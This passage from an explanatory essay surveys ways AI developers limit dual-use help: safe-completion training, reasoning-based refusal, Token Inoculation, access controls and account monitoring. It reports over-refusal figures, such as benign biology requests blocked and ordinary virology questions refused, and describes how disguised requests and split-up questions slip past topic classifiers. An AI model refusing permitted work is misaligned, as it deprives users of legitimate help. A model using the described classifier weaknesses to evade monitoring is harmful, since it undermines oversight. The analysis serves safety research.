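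Greater uplift on laboratory tasks would not translate directly into harm either. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters judged that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is an informed guess, and there is some reason for caution about such guesses, because a companion survey to the trial predicted that 27% of participants with models would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure.

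These participants were all novices and lacked nearly everything the work required. A harmless explanation would most help people who lack only the idea, but no public laboratory trial appears to have measured uplift for them.

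## What are the alternatives to refusing by topic?

Instead of training a model to refuse by topic, a developer can train it to judge its own answer, reason about what a request amounts to, or keep dangerous knowledge separate from harmless knowledge. The developer can also check who is asking. Each approach has some evidence or at least a worked-out argument behind it, but the harmless explanation of converging rays is a hard case for all of them.

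### Judging the answer

Safe completion is a training method that rewards the most helpful answer within safety limits and judges the model's output, not only the user's request. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. To explain the need for it, Yuan and colleagues compare two versions of a question about lighting fireworks. OpenAI's older model o3, which had refusal training, answered the neutral version in full but flatly refused the more suspicious one, although both asked for the same information.

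In the first of two training stages, a model receives a request together with OpenAI's written safety policy, reasons about the policy and answers. A second model discards the unsafe answers. The developers then train the model on the remaining reasoning and answers but leave the policy out of the request, so the model learns to apply the rules without seeing them. The trained model can answer in full, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest an alternative.

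In the second stage, the model tries out answers and receives a reward for each. One grader scores safety, s, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy. Another scores helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1, and gives credit for useful alternatives as well as direct help. The reward is the product of the two:

r = h × s

Suppose someone asks how to capture a fortress, and the model tries four answers. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

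| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan for a particular fortress | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same plan with some details missing | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| General history of sieges | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The general history gets the highest combined score. Because the formula multiplies the scores rather than adding them, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation.

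OpenAI also changed the policy that the graders apply. Its models used to refuse any request that sought or closely resembled advice on wrongdoing. The new test is "meaningful facilitation", meaning that an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. According to Yuan and colleagues, ideas can count as facilitation, as can procedures, troubleshooting and sensitive data. This test is close to refusing by consequence, but the user's stated intent still matters. If a user states a harmful aim, the model should refuse even general information that it would otherwise give.

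Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. This second comparison is more realistic but less controlled, because those models differ in many other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. A language model sorted the requests by apparent intent, marked each answer safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

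| Apparent intent | Safe completion vs refusal training, same model | GPT-5 Thinking vs o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer, slightly more helpful | 9 points safer, more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety, over 1 point more helpful | 10 points safer, more helpful |

The large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests is less alarming than it sounds, because a model can gain a point or two by refusing more constructively, without helping with the harmful task. The rating scale gives 1 for a flat refusal, 2 for safety advice and 3 for a suitable alternative.

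Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 requests related to illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the answers from the safe-completion version as safe, compared with 87% from the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained answer more helpful 30% of the time. So when only the training differs, safe completion seems to make a model much more helpful and slightly safer.

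It also makes the remaining mistakes less severe. On 620 requests related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Safe completion mainly affects one condition in the chain, the missing details of the target. A model can explain how sieges work without giving the figures for a particular fortress. Withholding the figures does little to stop someone who already has them and lacks only the idea. General answers can also be unsafe, as OpenSafeIntent showed.

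### When each answer is safe on its own

Each reward is based on a single answer. A grader that reads a medical question and a correct explanation of converging rays has no reason to mark the explanation down. If the same person asks a week later how many people an old road can carry, the answer may look just as harmless.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, recognises a version of this problem. Its list of cybersecurity threats includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole. Safe completion is still the main measure of how the model itself behaves, but OpenAI now surrounds it with several other safeguards:

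- A fast classifier scans every conversation for content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It passes anything it flags to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether the answer is dangerous enough to block.
- In higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity. They can pause an answer while a separate check takes place.
- Automated systems, and sometimes staff, review accounts that show a worrying pattern. OpenAI can restrict or ban these accounts, or give them a version of the model that refuses more.

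This arrangement brings topic back as the first filter. It resembles the two stages of MAC/FAC, a model of human memory, and may well have the same weakness. If a company screened for sieges this way, the reasoning model might detect that an explanation of tumour treatment has the structure of a siege plan, but the classifier would probably never pass the explanation on. Classifiers that read a model's internal activity could do better if the model somehow represents fortresses while it discusses tumours, but no public experiment appears to have tested this.

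Safeguards that check several conversations together could connect the medical question with the later one about roads. OpenAI reports that it has improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations. Such safeguards can't help if the person already knows about the roads or asks another company's model about them.

### Reasoning about the request

Refusal training may fail on unfamiliar requests because refusals are too easy to imitate. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained versions of Llama 3.1 to give direct refusals. The models refused almost all plainly harmful requests but answered many disguised ones. The models' internal representations of disguised requests were mixed with those of ordinary requests, as one would expect if they had learned a superficial cue.

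When the researchers took up to 128 answers to each request and counted the best one, the models did much better on disguised requests. They conclude that the models had enough information to refuse but didn't reliably use it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that refused at random 2% of the time would refuse at least once in 128 attempts about 92% of the time (1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 0.92).

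One alternative is to train models to reason before answering. Researchers gave GPT-4o harmful requests along with guidelines that told it to work in steps, check its reasoning, score that reasoning for safety and base its final answer on the score. They kept the responses that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal, then trained Llama models on those responses without including the guidelines.

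Across four kinds of disguised request, the average share that got a harmful answer fell from 61% to 16% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 69% to 15% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Two methods that directly adjust internal representations still did better on some tests. Average scores on programming, mathematics and tool use rose slightly, but those tests don't measure whether a model has started to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

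Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, tried to teach a similar habit with material mostly unrelated to safety. They used 72,000 trick questions derived from posts on a Chinese internet forum. One question of this kind is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A model that associates short distances with walking may recommend walking, even though the car has to get there too.

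During training, a frozen copy of the model receives an explanation of the trick. The model being trained answers without the explanation and learns to match the frozen copy's probabilities for each token of the answer. It therefore trains on its own answers instead of imitating a fixed one.

Across three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of safety tests, training on trick questions alone lowered the rate of unsafe or controversial answers by about nine percentage points on average. When ordinary safety training followed, the rate was 12 points lower than with safety training alone, but the refusal rate on safe questions in XSTest was also 0.8 to 2 points higher. With a stronger safety method, the additional improvement shrank to about two points, and over-refusal fell slightly.

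Each result comes from a single training run. The experiment also had no control group trained the same way on ordinary questions, so some of the improvement may come from the training method rather than the tricks.

The models' written reasoning suggests why the combination worked. A language model judged each piece of reasoning without knowing which version had written it. It assessed whether the reasoning correctly identified what the request was for, and whether a safety rule then controlled the response before any harmful planning began. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from adding trick questions before safety training.

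| Model | Identified the task | Safety rule took control |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −1.94 | +14.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.85 | +15.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.05 | +15.30 |

The small changes in identifying the task could be due to chance. So the training apparently made the models more likely to act on what they had already recognised, but not much better at seeing through misleading wording, which was the original idea.

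Wang, Xu and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of when this training should carry over to new disguises. In simplified form, the average amount by which a disguise shifts the model's representation of a harmful request has an upper limit:

average shift ≤ ρ(A cos α + L sin α)

ρ is how much the disguise changes the surface of the request, and α is the angle between that change and the kinds of change that the trick questions covered. A gets smaller as the model learns to solve trick questions, while L is the model's sensitivity to changes that the questions didn't cover. The training should help when α is 0°, because only A matters then, but it isn't guaranteed to help when α is 90°, where only L matters. The researchers did not measure these quantities, so the formula is only a qualitative explanation and can't predict how well the method will work.

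The formula also assumes that the disguise leaves the request's real purpose unchanged. That is true of a siege plan in which the fortress is called a cake, but a medical student's question about tumours has no hidden purpose. Both kinds of reasoning training therefore strengthen the last condition in the chain, the safeguard's response, mainly against disguised disclosure and much less against transfer.

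### Keeping dangerous knowledge and marking it

Filtering and unlearning are meant to leave a model with less dangerous knowledge. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, take the opposite approach with a method called Token Inoculation, published in July. They argue that a model can refuse more precisely if it knows the answers it has to refuse. The method has three steps:

1. **Scoring.** A program scores sentences from biology texts by whether their meaning is closer to that of sentences with laboratory keywords or sentences with clinical ones.
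2. **Marking.** The developers put a special marker before each sentence that scores above a threshold, about 40% of the total, and continue training the model on the texts.
3. **Separating.** They train the model to give hazardous answers to a set of questions when the marker is present, and to refuse some of the same questions when it is absent.

In normal use, the company leaves the marker out, so the model should refuse. The table shows how often versions of Qwen2.5-14B answered multiple-choice questions correctly. Lower scores are better on the hazardous questions, and higher scores are better on the harmless ones, which cover biology and non-scientific subjects.

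| Version | Hazardous biology | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Unlearning with a method called RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |

Ordinary refusal training blocked the most hazardous answers but also made the model much less useful. On 166 questions about ordinary virology, which is close to the hazardous material, the version with refusal training refused 97. The version with Token Inoculation refused only 33, but a virology student would still have about one question in five refused.

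Lee, Han and Yun then tested whether knowledge itself makes refusal more precise. They varied the share of correct answers among the hazardous training answers from 30% to 100% and kept the other training data the same. They measured the result with a score for selectivity:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless virology / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

A model that refuses both kinds of question equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1. In 24 training runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were more selective, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The correlation was 0.68 in 15 runs with longer written answers.

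This is decent evidence, but knowledge may not be the whole explanation. Training on wrong answers also teaches the model less clearly what it should refuse, which could make its refusals less precise. Leaving out some correct answers, instead of replacing them with wrong ones, would help separate the two explanations.

The obvious objection to this method is that the dangerous knowledge stays in the model. With the marker in place, the model answered 80.4% of the hazardous questions correctly, slightly more than the original model did. Lee, Han and Yun therefore intend the method only for models that a company runs on its own computers, where users can't access the parameters. In the chain of conditions, the method makes the safeguard more precise and keeps the details of the target out of ordinary answers.

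The scoring is another weakness, because it depends on how closely a sentence's wording resembles the chosen keywords. If a developer marked siege texts this way, a sentence about sending columns down several roads would probably get the marker, but one about aiming rays from several directions would not.

### Does a grasp of analogy also help with defence?

A model that understands that rays and soldiers play the same role poses a risk, because it could help someone transfer the principle of convergence from one problem to the other. But the same understanding might also make the model better at recognising a plan for capturing a fortress that is disguised in medical language.

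Token Inoculation supports part of this argument. Hazardous and harmless virology share much of their vocabulary, so the experiment shows that a model can use knowledge of a subject to distinguish requests that look alike but differ in what their answers would enable someone to do. The experiment did not test whether a model can also recognise requests that look different but work in the same way.

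The trick-question experiment is less encouraging. Its models became safer without becoming noticeably better at identifying what a disguised request was for. This suggests that failure to recognise a request's purpose was not the main obstacle in that experiment. All three models were small, though, so larger differences in ability might still matter.

Spotting the analogy is also harder for the model than for the reader. A besieger who reads about tumours needs to compare the explanation with only one target, but a model answering the medical question doesn't know the target, so it would have to compare the explanation with every harmful plan that might have the same structure. Leading models can usually map two situations when both are in the prompt, but that is a much smaller task than searching through all possible targets.

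Skill at analogy probably helps a model most when a request refers to a harmful target in disguise, because the model can then recognise the target. When someone asks a sincere question about tumours, a model with more of this skill could infer only that a stranger might apply the answer elsewhere, which is true of a great deal of useful knowledge.

### Checking the person

An evacuation planner and an attacker could ask the same question about the roads to a fortress, and a model can't check which one is asking. An honest explanation can backfire, as it seems to have done for the students in Campbell and colleagues' study who said they had permission.

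Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes using outside evidence about the user. Experts would sort sensitive content into categories and choose a suitable check for each one. When the model starts to give an answer, a classifier would identify its category, and the system would look up whether the user had passed the check. If not, it could refuse and explain which check was missing, or, in doubtful cases, log the answer for review. For the fortress, the categories might look like this:

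| Content | Risk | Check |
|---|---|---|
| History of the castle | Low | None |
| How engineers estimate what a road can carry | Moderate | Proof of identity |
| Survey of the roads to this fortress | High | Professional certificate |

Access control addresses one form of the problem of combining answers. Someone who splits a harmful question into several innocent-looking ones would need the right credentials for each sensitive part. In the chain of conditions, access control restricts who can get the details of the target, and it gives the safeguard information that users can't fake by rewording their questions.

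Access control works less well when harmful knowledge is made up of ordinary parts. Wybitul acknowledges that some harmful knowledge may break down into pieces that are all essential for harmless work. The principle of converging forces is an extreme case, because almost any sensible scheme would make it freely available. A developer could restrict it only by requiring people to prove their identity before learning how radiotherapy works.

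Wybitul did not test the proposal. The argument for it is strongest when a company requires verification only for requests the model would otherwise refuse, because users then lose nothing and some gain access. Requiring verification for answers that are now freely available would burden users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The effect would be uneven, though, because the rule would cover a large share of a microbiologist's questions and almost none of a lawyer's.

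Wybitul also discusses several other costs:

- **Privacy.** The system would link people's real identities to sensitive questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.
- **Fairness.** Some countries don't offer the required certificates, so legitimate researchers there could lose access. Students and independent researchers might have the same problem.
- **Administration.** An identity check costs less than two dollars, but experts would have to define the categories, and staff would have to handle people whose qualifications don't fit the standard forms.

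OpenAI already gives more permissive models to people who defend computer systems through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it describes as having graduated tiers. A similar programme covers biology research for approved organisations. According to OpenAI, one form of access for defenders raised GPT-6 Astra's completion rate on tasks that require demonstrating a software flaw from 2.4% to 92%. In a separate test of arbitrary cybersecurity requests, the model still fully completed only 3.5%.

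These figures show that a company can allow one kind of help without allowing every kind. They don't show how often approved users misuse that help, and OpenAI lists compromised accounts and use outside an approved purpose among the risks.

TechInformed reports that Anthropic went further with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to make generally available. Restricted access creates problems for small organisations such as hospitals and school districts, which may lack the staff to use these models directly. OpenAI plans to reach them through security companies and other intermediaries, which gives those intermediaries more responsibility for preventing misuse.

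### The price of catching analogies

Developers could extend each of these methods to harmless explanations. A safe-completion grader could penalize any principle that has a harmful use, and guidelines could require a model to consider how a reader might apply an answer in another field. Token Inoculation could mark sentences about converging forces, and access controls could require an identity check to see them.

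A safeguard against analogical transfer would make a model a poor teacher, because it would restrict the comparisons between fields that help students understand and remember a principle.

Even much narrower safeguards can block benign requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as generally better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at both handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals. In biology, however, the system card reports a trade-off. SecureBio found that the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but also blocked 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. Those requests are plainly about biology, whereas a safeguard against distant analogies would have to screen requests on every topic.

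OpenAI reduces some of the drawbacks of refusing by topic by applying its strictest boundary only to accounts that it considers risky. This again requires judging intent, which is difficult, but from a pattern of questions instead of a single one. OpenAI itself calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool that may flag valuable defensive work. It might also flag a radiotherapist who often asks about medieval warfare.
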